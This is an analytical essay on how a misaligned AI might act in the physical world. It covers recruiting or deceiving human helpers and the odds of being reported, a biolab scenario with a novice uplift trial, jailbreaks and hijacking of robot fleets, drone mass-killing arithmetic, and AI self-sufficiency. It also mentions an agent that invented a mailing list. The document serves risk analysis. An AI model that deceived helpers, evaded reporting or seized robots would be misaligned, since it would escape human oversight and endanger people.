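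Many of the other posts were about practical problems, such as losing a tool that people had built their work around. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also found that users in the campaign were not just fond of the old model but questioned whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. OpenAI (2026) said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work.

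Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by the time it retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million using ChatGPT that day, and an AI looking for helpers might need only a few of them.

Their attachment did lead to action. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the most striking example. These users tried to keep something like the model available, but they could make only imitations because OpenAI has never published its parameters. Everything they did was legal, and most of it was easy. The protests delayed the model's retirement by about six months but didn't prevent it.

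### Hiring people

The hiring site RentAHuman claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July 2026, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But signing up takes little effort, and there seems to be much less paid work than that number suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no record of a worker filling them. An Ars Technica reporter who tried the site earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

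Half of the tasks paid $25 or less per worker, so a thousand such errands would cost about $25,000. Workers had no reliable way to find out who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 tasks as coming from a human, including all 99 submitted through its software channels.

Some of the tasks asked for help with fake accounts, impersonation or getting past identity checks. These posts are evidence that someone requested such help, but not that workers provided it. The researchers found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with only one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time, though screening could have made the worst requests much harder to post.

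AI agents have also hired staff for longer jobs. Fortune (2026) describes shops and cafés where Andon Labs, an AI research company, lets AI agents make the decisions. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. An AI acting in secret would have to hire workers without such a company or set one up.

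Luna seems to have been better at hiring people than at supervising them. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, a part-time employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". A shop can survive an absent manager, but a secret project would be more likely to fail if the AI in charge couldn't tell whether its helpers were doing the work.

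### Organising events

The storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares mention took place in San Francisco in June 2025. AI Digest, which runs a long experiment with AI agents, had let four of them choose a goal, and they decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 came. One agent invented a budget and a mailing list of 93 people, and the group spent four days searching for the list, even after several humans told them it didn't exist. They couldn't book a venue, so they held the event in a park.

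The agents depended on a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, to run the event in person. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls emailing them repeatedly for instructions. She received the slides at 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she was due to arrive. Her patience shows that people will sometimes put up with a disorganised AI, at least when the task is harmless and they find it interesting.

Newer agents organised another event in June 2026, with a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that they planned it much more competently, though a language model wrote the account and some details may be wrong. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did. When a guest held up a coat hanger to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers. Agents that rely on people to act for them may also need those people to tell them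 what is happening.

### From a party to a crime

None of the cases above shows that an AI could get sustained help with a serious crime. Giving away part of a £1 bonus or going to a party is a small, legal act that is over the same day. Someone who gave sustained help with a serious crime could go to prison, and would have many opportunities to change their mind.

Asking people openly would be risky even if some were willing. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would agree to help and one in 100 would report the request to someone who acted on it. If the AI asked people one at a time, its chance of finding a helper before someone reported it would be:

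0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09, or about one in eleven

These numbers are invented, and an AI could improve its odds by approaching only people it already knew well. Someone who confides in a chatbot for a year might reveal a great deal about what they would agree to. Human groups often recruit people for serious crimes in a similar way, through friendship and shared beliefs.

An AI that deceived people into helping it would not need to find willing criminals. Someone who thinks they are doing an ordinary job has no reason to report it, and can't reveal a plan they don't know about. But people have to believe the lie, and in the UK institute's exercise the software maintainer refused the agent's code despite its invented identities. Deception also works better for delivering a parcel than for skilled work, because skilled workers usually need to know what they are making.

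### A couple of assistants with a laboratory

The strongest claim about human helpers appears on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, where Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". If true, this would matter a great deal, because an AI that needed two people would have much less trouble than one that needed two thousand. The claim makes assumptions about knowledge, skill, materials and secrecy.

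The AI would have to know what to make and correctly predict how the product would behave in people. Human scientists rarely manage this without many experiments, because living things often respond in unexpected ways. Each round of experiments takes time and gives someone another chance to notice. A superintelligence might need far fewer rounds, but nobody knows how many fewer, and believers and sceptics probably disagree most about this.

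The assistants would also have to do the work well. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which workers have but haven't written down, such as how healthy cells look or how to notice that something has gone slightly wrong. An AI could watch through a camera and guide an assistant, but it would still depend on the assistant's manual skill.

"Access to a biolab" could mean using an existing laboratory or building one. An existing laboratory has general equipment, but also colleagues, safety officers and suppliers who keep records. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. If the AI's human assistants built their own laboratory, they would avoid the colleagues but have to buy far more.

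Secrecy is the best reason for the AI to keep the group small. If each helper has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, the plan will stay secret about 90% of the time with two helpers (0.95² ≈ 0.90), 36% with twenty, and less than 1% with a hundred. Needing a few more specialists than expected would therefore make exposure much more likely.

History gives some support to each side. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. The FBI concluded that a single skilled scientist was behind the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. One person with the right training and workplace can therefore be more dangerous than a large organisation without them. But five deaths are very far from extinction, and an AI that still needed human workers would lose them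 if it killed everyone.

### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for missing laboratory skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus that doesn't cause disease. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, and the participants had no human teachers.

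The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

However, a later analysis that combined all five tasks gave an 85.5% probability that the AI helped. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74–2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a greater proportion of participants reached the step with AI than without it.

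Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4% to succeed with it, but few in either group did. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one.

Some of the failures also happened because the models often gave wrong technical answers, which newer models might get right. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. About 40% of the participants with AI access never showed a model a picture of their work.

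The trial made some things easier than they would be for an AI's secret helpers. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one complete project. The trial made other things harder by using novices. Trained biologists would need much less help with the manual work, but there are fewer of them and they would be much more likely to realise what they were making, so an AI that wanted unsuspecting helpers might have to accept unskilled ones.

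In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, which are developers' reports on their own models. Hong and colleagues cite these among their examples of strong performance on biology tests, but warn that such results may overstate how much the models help in a real laboratory. However, the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the researchers say their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case. A similar trial with trained participants and current models would better test the claim about assistants.

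### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for skilled assistants, because computer-controlled machines measure liquids, move samples and take readings. Some companies run experiments for customers who never visit. Anthropic's hardware standard could let AI agents operate laboratory instruments directly.

Tacit knowledge matters less once engineers have built a procedure into a machine, because the machine doesn't need to learn the procedure by practice. Automation also leaves fewer people who might question an experiment's purpose. An AI that could run many experiments quickly might not have to predict everything correctly in advance, which would weaken one of the best objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

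But engineers have to automate each procedure first, and they have the most reason to automate common ones. People still load the supplies, clear blockages and repair the machines. Genentech's researchers had to tell Claude that foam was causing its errors, and an AI working in secret would lack that kind of knowledge. Someone who could look at the machine in person might need very little training, so automation could replace two skilled assistants with one unskilled one.

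Automated laboratories also leave better evidence than a person working alone at a bench, because the machines record every instruction. A company that runs experiments for others can check what its customers order. There are still few such companies, so governments could regulate them all fairly easily. These safeguards would be weaker if many people came to own cheap automated equipment, or if the companies left the checking to another AI.

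### Digital or physical

Under the definitions used here, people who work for an AI are part of a digital channel, and so is an automated laboratory unless the AI controls the laboratory's robots directly.

Other people could reasonably draw the line between digital and physical channels elsewhere, and much of the argument about robots depends on where they draw it. Mueller agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI in a data centre would need human help, and how that help is classified doesn't change how likely a technician is to give it. If the help counts as a physical channel, Mueller is right that a purely digital AI can't do the worst harm, and nearly every scenario in which an AI needs no body becomes a physical one. If it counts as digital, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AI needs no robots.

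The definition can still mislead people about what to guard against. Those who equate physical danger with robots might feel safe because few capable robots exist, and overlook two people working for an AI in a laboratory. If they think of digital danger as hacking, they might rely on network security, which does not stop a technician who has agreed to help. The useful protections against this route depend on people: suppliers who check orders, colleagues who ask questions, and helpers who can refuse. An AI that used robots for the same work would remove the possibility of a helper refusing.

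## Robots and autonomous weapons

Robots under an AI's control can't refuse orders, go to the police or ask for more money. This is their main advantage over human helpers, and it would matter most to an AI that wanted to use force. But most robots now in use are small household machines or arms fixed to a factory floor, so they would help such an AI much less than their numbers suggest. Armed drones are the most important exception.

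### The case for the physical channel

In a post announcing Convergent Robotics, their research lab for the safety of physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that robots are a cause for concern. They emphasise that robots act on the world directly, so people often can't undo the harm. This is true, but not only of robots. The harm is also irreversible when a hacked pump floods a street and kills people, or when a soldier kills someone.

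The argument about consent is stronger. Coup leaders normally need thousands of soldiers to go along with them. In a heavily automated army, they might need only a few people at the top. A misaligned AI that controlled the machines itself might not need even those few. Mechanics and fuel suppliers could still refuse to work for it, but that would take longer to have an effect than soldiers refusing to shoot.

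Alt and colleagues also expect fleets of robots to be hard to switch off, since someone may have to visit each machine in a warehouse, hospital or home. Once companies have rebuilt their workplaces around machines, as some ports and warehouses already have, people lose the practical knowledge they would need to take the work back. Alt and colleagues compare this to cities built around cars, which are now hard to change.

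Companies and governments are installing robots for economic reasons, so an AI that wanted robots to be widespread would not have to persuade anyone to build them. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes robotics central to its industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

### How many robots there are

Robots differ so much in ability that a single total would mean little. The figures for factory robots come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and the federation's figures for service and consumer robots come from a release printed in Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). For driverless taxis, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) gives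 the size of Waymo's fleet, and Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) counts the vehicles on the Texas state register. The humanoid figure is an estimate by the market research company Counterpoint, reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint: Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Passed 16,000 in Q3* (2026). The drone figure comes from a plan that Ukraine's defence ministry announced in early 2025.

| Machine | Latest figure | Main limit on the harm it could do |
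|---|---|---|
| Fixed industrial robots | 5 million in operation, over 600,000 installed in 2025 | They can reach only people beside them |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Many only carry goods, guide visitors or clean floors |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Most are small household machines |
| Driverless taxis | About 4,000 at Waymo in October 2026, and 1,302 Tesla vehicles registered in Texas in November | They stay on roads, in a limited number of cities |
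| Humanoid robots | Over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 | Clumsy hands and short battery life |
| Small attack drones | About 4.5 million in Ukraine's purchasing plan for 2025 | Short range, and people have to arm and launch them |

Governments publish no comparable count of armed ground vehicles, naval drones or missiles that can choose their own targets. The Texas figure may also overstate the number of Tesla taxis on the road, because a registered vehicle isn't necessarily in service.

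Driverless taxis are the machines in the table that could most easily kill a stranger without an added weapon. But even on the pessimistic assumption that each of Waymo's 4,000 cars killed ten people before anyone stopped it, the toll would be 40,000, about the number of people who die on American roads in an ordinary year. That would be a terrible attack, but far short of mass death. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would raise the toll to 200,000 on the same assumption.

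The number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain, with the highest estimate more than twice the lowest. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 worldwide according to one research company, over 22,000 according to Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone according to a Chinese industry alliance. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of an industry body who put Chinese shipments above 40,000. The two highest figures came from bodies with an interest in the industry's success.

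Some of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The federation counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, because it included only those taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial or professional work. Even these were often not used for such work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* quotes the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, as saying that many went to research institutions or to companies that used them to collect training data.

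Production is growing fast. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier. Bank of America forecast 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, so shipments would nearly double every year. By Counterpoint's count, the 2026 forecast was too high, because makers would have to ship 52,000 robots in the last three months of the year after shipping about 16,000 in the previous three. But by the highest Chinese count, they could easily reach it.

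Most of the recent growth in the use of humanoid robots has come from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses are still testing whether they are useful. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects one Chinese theme park company to have about 1,000 of its robots by the end of 2026. A robot that greets visitors is probably not physically capable of taking over a power station.

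### Hands, batteries and repairs

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, doubts that robots can learn real dexterity from data that leaves out touch. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he explains that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, and that people rely on them constantly to adjust their grip. Many companies train robots on videos of people working or on recordings of people steering a robot remotely, neither of which captures what a worker's fingers feel.

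Robots might not need to copy the human hand, however. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the moderator mentions an argument based on driverless cars. Their cameras can't do everything a human eye does, but radar and laser sensors make up for some of the difference. A robot hand could similarly combine a crude sense of pressure with sensors that people don't have. This is plausible, but manual work requires contact with objects, while driving mostly means avoiding contact.

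Lee thinks energy, reliability and repair costs are an even bigger problem than hands. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. For most tasks, he says, a simpler robot can already do 90% of the job more cheaply, as long as a person puts the box of parts next to it. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* also notes that humanoids have to compete with existing automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs.

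Humanoid robots already sell for far less than a million dollars. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says AgiBot took in about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That averages at most about $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. A cheap robot can still be expensive to use if it breaks down often, and its price doesn't show how well its hands work.

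Charging time and breakdowns also shrink the force that a misaligned AI could field. The 38,000 humanoids shipped in nine months slightly outnumber New York City's police officers. If each robot had to charge for as long as it worked, only 19,000 could be active at once. If three in ten were also waiting for repairs, the number would fall to about 13,300, scattered across many cities. These proportions are guesses, but a much larger share of the robots would have to be working at once before humanoids could hold territory.

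The limits matter less for a single attack. Holding a city means patrolling it every day, while a drone or car can kill someone within minutes and only has to work once. Injuring a person also takes much less dexterity than replacing a bearing in a turbine. Brooks and Lee therefore give good reasons to doubt that robots could soon replace human workers, but weaker reasons to doubt that robots could hurt people.

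### Bodies or brains

Cotra agrees that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet but, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks their software is a bigger problem than their hardware. She believes the same was true of driverless cars. If Lee is right, many of the robots already sold would stay clumsy no matter how intelligent the AI controlling them was.

Remote control provides a rough test of whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a person steering the robot remotely can do a task that it can't do alone, its body is good enough and its software is the limitation. The federation says that most current uses of humanoids remain specialised and often require a human operator. This supports Cotra's view for those uses, but not for work that even a skilled operator can't do through the robot's hands, such as threading a cable by feel.

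The software is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. One of the best known is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. Alt and colleagues credit it with impressive results in kitchens and bedrooms it had never encountered. They note that 97.6% of its training examples came from other kinds of robots, web images and similar sources, so it seems to have transferred much of what it learned to a new setting.

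Success rates on long tasks have been much less impressive. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition run by Stanford researchers, set 50 household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry used an adapted version of π0.5 and scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Physical Intelligence's next major system, π*0.6, learned from its own practice on real robots. The company reported in November 2025 that this roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry.

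Neither result settles the argument. A competition in simulation removes most hardware problems, so a score of 26% suggests the software was still poor at long tasks. The gains from practice suggest the software can improve quickly when a company concentrates on a few tasks. Both results are about a year old, and robot software may have improved since then. Alt and colleagues also point to tests in which models trained on large, varied sets of robot data still failed at unfamiliar manual tasks.

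### Security flaws in robots

A misaligned AI could get control of a robot by breaking into it, by giving orders to the language model that runs it, or by being that model. Researchers have demonstrated weaknesses relevant to the first two routes.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to make language models accept harmful orders on three systems: an Nvidia model for self-driving cars, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. They reported success rates of up to 100% on all three. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but the experiment shows that training a model to refuse harmful requests can do little to stop an outsider from controlling the robot.

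Robots can also follow written instructions that they see. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which researchers misled real robots with text placed in their surroundings, and the attacks worked in different lighting and from different distances and angles. Alt and colleagues also report that models which recognise a danger in the abstract have failed to act safely when they encountered it in a particular scene. A robot may therefore be unsafe even if its language model answers questions about safety well.

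In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a more direct weakness in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An intruder could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within wireless range on its own. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems.

This research shows that manufacturers have sold thousands of walking robots with worse security than a decent laptop, though none of it involved an AI that chose to attack robots on its own. AI agents have since become much better at finding security flaws.

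### Whether one flaw could reach a whole fleet

One software flaw could probably affect most robots of the same model, because they run the same software and get their updates from the same company. The best precedent is a car recall in 2015. After two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the same flaw. No criminal is known to have exploited it, so the case shows how many vehicles one flaw can affect, but not that anyone could have attacked them all at once.

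The humanoid market is unusually concentrated. According to ITHome, AgiBot made 28.8% of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, Unitree made 26.1%, and the top five makers together made 85%. A flaw in all of AgiBot's new robots would have affected about 4,600 machines from that quarter alone. It would have affected Unitree's robots only if they used the same vulnerable part. Factory robots have more makers and are often on separate networks, so a single flaw is less likely to reach most of them.

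If a fleet of robots is always online, the manufacturer can fix or stop every robot at once, but an intruder who gets into the manufacturer's systems may be able to command them all. If the robots work offline, an intruder has to reach each one separately, but so does anyone who wants to shut them down. If 1,000 technicians could each disable ten robots a day, they would need two days to disable the 20,000 humanoids that AgiBot had built by September 2026, and 100 days to disable a fleet of a million.

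Short battery life would help the technicians a great deal. A robot with a two-hour battery stops unless it can reach a charger, and people can cut the power to chargers without going near the robot. Longer-lasting batteries may be welcome as a solution to Lee's problem, but they would also remove this safeguard.

### Autonomous weapons

An armed drone does not need dexterous hands or a long working life. Most small attack drones in the war in Ukraine still have a human pilot, who watches through the drone's camera and chooses the target. Jamming often breaks the radio link, so manufacturers have added software that can follow a chosen target for the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

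Some weapons software automates the approach to a target, while a person still decides whom to attack. Weapons that also select the target exist, but evidence of their use is limited. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether any of these drones had killed someone without human direction.

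Jamming gives armies a strong reason to build drones that choose their own targets, since these need no radio link. But without a link, a drone can't receive an order to stop. Fully autonomous drones are not obviously easier for a misaligned AI to take over than remote-controlled ones. The AI would have to change an autonomous drone's software before launch, whereas it could redirect a remote-controlled drone in flight if it got into the control system.

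### Numbers needed for mass killing

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin estimated what it would take to kill everyone with drones. The title refers to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt people down. Turchin assumes that each drone destroys itself and kills one person, that none fails, and that the world has about 10 billion people. At $30 each, the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018, the drones would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery.

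He considered that too expensive even for a superpower, which is doubtful, because the United States spends more than that on its armed forces every year. The price per drone is a better objection. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total varies enormously:

| Price per drone | Where the price comes from | Cost of 8.2 billion drones |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Rough price of a small Ukrainian attack drone in 2025 | $3.3 trillion |
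| $30 | Cheap camera drone in 2018 | $246 billion |
| $10 | Turchin's upper limit for a practical weapon | $82 billion |
| $1 | Price he thought mass production could reach | $8.2 billion |

Turchin reached his lowest price estimates by assuming that costs fall sevenfold when production rises a thousandfold. He thought this could make tens of billions of military drones possible in the 2020s. Actual production has been far lower. At the rate Ukraine planned to buy drones in 2025, buying one for every person alive would take about 1,800 years. Real weapons also cost much more than the toys he based his estimates on, because they need a warhead, a stronger battery and a radio that works despite jamming.

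Delivering the drones would be at least as hard as producing them. The small drones Turchin describes can fly for about ten minutes and cover 1–2 kilometres. A billion of them would weigh 100,000 tonnes even at 100 grams each, so someone would have to load them onto cargo ships and bring them close to the victims. He thinks they could threaten the whole world only if they had a range of more than 1,000 kilometres or if larger drones carried them. People on remote islands and in submarines might still survive.

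Turchin also lists social conditions, including a world war or arms race and defences that lag behind attacks. He concludes that extinction by drones alone is technically possible but unlikely, and gives it a probability of about 1%, without stating a time period. This figure is his judgement and does not come from the calculation. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a war that also involves nuclear or biological weapons.

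Mass death looks less remote than extinction. Ukraine has planned for several million drones in a single year, so the number needed to kill millions of people is no longer implausible. But armies use up these drones nearly as fast as they receive them, soldiers have to carry them to the front, and most either hit vehicles or trenches or miss. An AI would need control of large stockpiles and a way to launch the drones without soldiers, and no army is known to have both.

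Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine the barriers to causing a global catastrophe with swarms. They treat the combination of AI with nuclear weapons as a separate danger and identify six ways it could raise the risk. A nuclear missile can kill far more people than any drone, but it guides itself after launch, so an AI that triggered the launch with a false command would be using a connected machine, not a robot.

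### The Skynet fallacy

Matthew Butterick, a writer, programmer and lawyer, thinks it is a mistake to picture a robot army. In *Domination*, he calls this the "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. He asks why an AI would spend its resources on the complicated job of building humanoid soldiers when it could use simpler and cheaper methods. He argues that film-makers choose robots because they look exciting, so their scenarios are inherently unlikely.

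The argument about cost is convincing for an AI that has to build its own army. It would need factories, materials and years of work, all of which people could notice. The argument about films is weaker, because an exciting scenario can also be realistic. Small drones that hunt soldiers, for example, were once science fiction and are now in use.

Butterick expects that an AI needing physical work done would use people, since they are plentiful and easy to manipulate. He sees no difference between a robot with a rifle and an AI that picks targets for a human with a rifle. There is a difference as long as the human can refuse, but it becomes very small if soldiers approve whatever the AI suggests. Butterick is right that this could happen without any new robot.

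In *A rant against robots*, an online post that predates commercial driverless taxis, the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang argues that large-scale algorithms such as YouTube's recommendation system matter more than robots because they control the flow of information to huge numbers of people. He writes that an algorithm that could get a 3D printer to make killer drones would be much more dangerous than any of the drones. He also argues that using robots as the example of AI makes it seem easy to unplug, whereas even the head of Google might struggle to interrupt a system spread across many data centres.

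One reader replied that an algorithm doesn't become distributed automatically, and that many programs run on one computer with an off switch. Hoang's point about unplugging also seems to contradict Alt and colleagues, who think robots are harder to shut down than other AI, but both can be right because Hoang is thinking of one robot and they are thinking of a fleet. If a data centre does most of the fleet's planning, cutting the connection would leave the robots able to balance and walk but barely able to plan what to do next. It would have much less effect if each robot carried its own capable model.

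The main reply to Butterick is that an AI could take over existing robots, as with the hijacked fleet of cars, instead of building its own. Turchin expects that an AI more capable than people would use existing military machines if it hadn't had time to invent new weapons. An AI that took over an army of robots would also need less intelligence to cause a catastrophe, because the robots' makers would already have solved the hard problems of finding and attacking people.

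An AI that hacked existing robots wouldn't have to manufacture its own, but most of the machines in the table were built for particular jobs and would be nearly useless for anything else. Hacking every robot vacuum cleaner in the world would cause a lot of annoyance and perhaps some fires. Military robots are different because they are designed to kill, and an AI wouldn't need to hack them if a government put it in charge of them. For now, an AI that captured every robot in the world would control millions of factory arms that are fixed in place, and it would need people to repair them.

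## Whether an AI could survive without people

An AI that killed everyone would lose its repair crews as well as its opponents. This is the strongest objection to the idea that a misaligned AI could cause extinction through computers alone. It has three premises:

1. An AI that needs to keep running won't kill the people who keep it running until something else can do their work.
2. Today people do that work, in mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres.
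3. Only robots, or something equivalent, could replace them.

If all three are true, an AI has to wait until machines can do the physical work before deliberately causing human extinction, however good it is at hacking or persuasion. The same applies to causing mass death that would leave too few of the workers it needs.

Timothy B. Lee made an early version of the objection in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, replace failing servers or drive delivery trucks. Driverless vehicles have weakened the last example, but the first two still hold.

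### What self-sufficiency would require

The objection would no longer hold once a self-sufficient AI existed. In her newsletter post *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". She counts as part of that population the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

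Under this definition, self-sufficiency depends on where companies have deployed AI as well as on how capable it is. An AI that could run a power station would not be self-sufficient if the owners still employed people to run it. Cotra thinks this makes the milestone more useful, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

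Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power lines, buildings and chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI that wasn't self-sufficient might keep running for some time after the last person died. Most power stations would shut down within days or weeks without operators and fuel deliveries, but a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer. If it had 10,000 chips, 10% of the working chips failed each year, and nothing else broke, it would still have 5,000 after about six and a half years and 1,000 after about 22 years. In practice the cooling pumps or the electrical equipment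 would probably fail sooner. The AI would therefore have some time, perhaps years, to build the industry it lacked. Cotra allows that AIs in this position might find a creative solution, but they would have to do so using only the robots that already existed.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left. For example, a farm might produce 100 tonnes of grain a year with workers and machines, but only five with workers alone. It reaches adequacy when the machines can produce any grain on their own. It reaches parity when they can produce more than five tonnes on their own, since losing the machines would then reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when they can produce more than 100 tonnes on their own, because the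 people are then lowering output.

Real farms have not reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers can grow, but without people they would sit idle. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy. She expects that a huge team of AI agents would get stuck within weeks without human help, though she wouldn't be totally shocked if they could already make slow progress. It is hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to agents that could barely do it.

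She also uses AI research as her example of parity, which she expects a couple of years after adequacy. At that stage, firing the human researchers would still slow progress, but switching off the AIs would slow it more. Chess programs passed the supremacy milestone some time ago. A person teamed with a chess program can draw against another program only by playing every move their own program recommends.

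Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in what Cotra calls AI production, which covers everything from mines to power stations. But bare adequacy might not be enough, because a self-sufficient population of AIs must at least replace what wears out. If it lost 10% of its chips every year and its automated factories could replace only 2%, it would die out despite having a working industry.

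### Two forecasts

In their 2026 debate, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and she had written in her January post that it might come within five. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee bases his forecast mostly on his experience writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship delivered lunch with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance labour, and thin profits. He also recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99% of driving situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict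 how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

These are good examples of robots spreading more slowly than their early performance suggested. But delivering lunch is not very profitable, so investors had little reason to hurry. Companies would have a much stronger incentive to automate a chip factory, and Cotra's forecast relies on that incentive. She expects companies to automate physical work and office work at the same time, using AI systems much more intelligent than today's.

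Lee thinks repairs would remain a problem even after factories could make robots cheaply. He imagines a robot that works for a week until a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If robots did the repairs themselves and each repair took one day of a robot's work, a seventh of their work would go to repairs, which might be tolerable. If each took seven days, the robots would do nothing but repair one another. Robots can maintain themselves only if each does more work between breakdowns than its next repair requires, counting the work of mining, refining and machining the spare parts.

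### The time needed to build 100 million robots

Lee thinks it would take 10–20 years to get from a prototype with the abilities of a human body to somewhere between 100 million and a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If makers produce 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year, the total after *n* years is:

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

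After 13 years the total is about 82 million, and it passes 100 million early in the fourteenth year. With faster doubling or a higher starting point, it would get there much sooner.

| Path | Time until 100 million have been built |
|---|---|
| Starts at 10,000 a year, doubles every year | A little over 13 years |
| Starts at 10,000 a year, doubles every six months | A little over 7 years |
| Starts at 50,000 a year, doubles every year | Just under 11 years |
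| Starts at 50,000 a year, doubles every six months | Just under 6 years |
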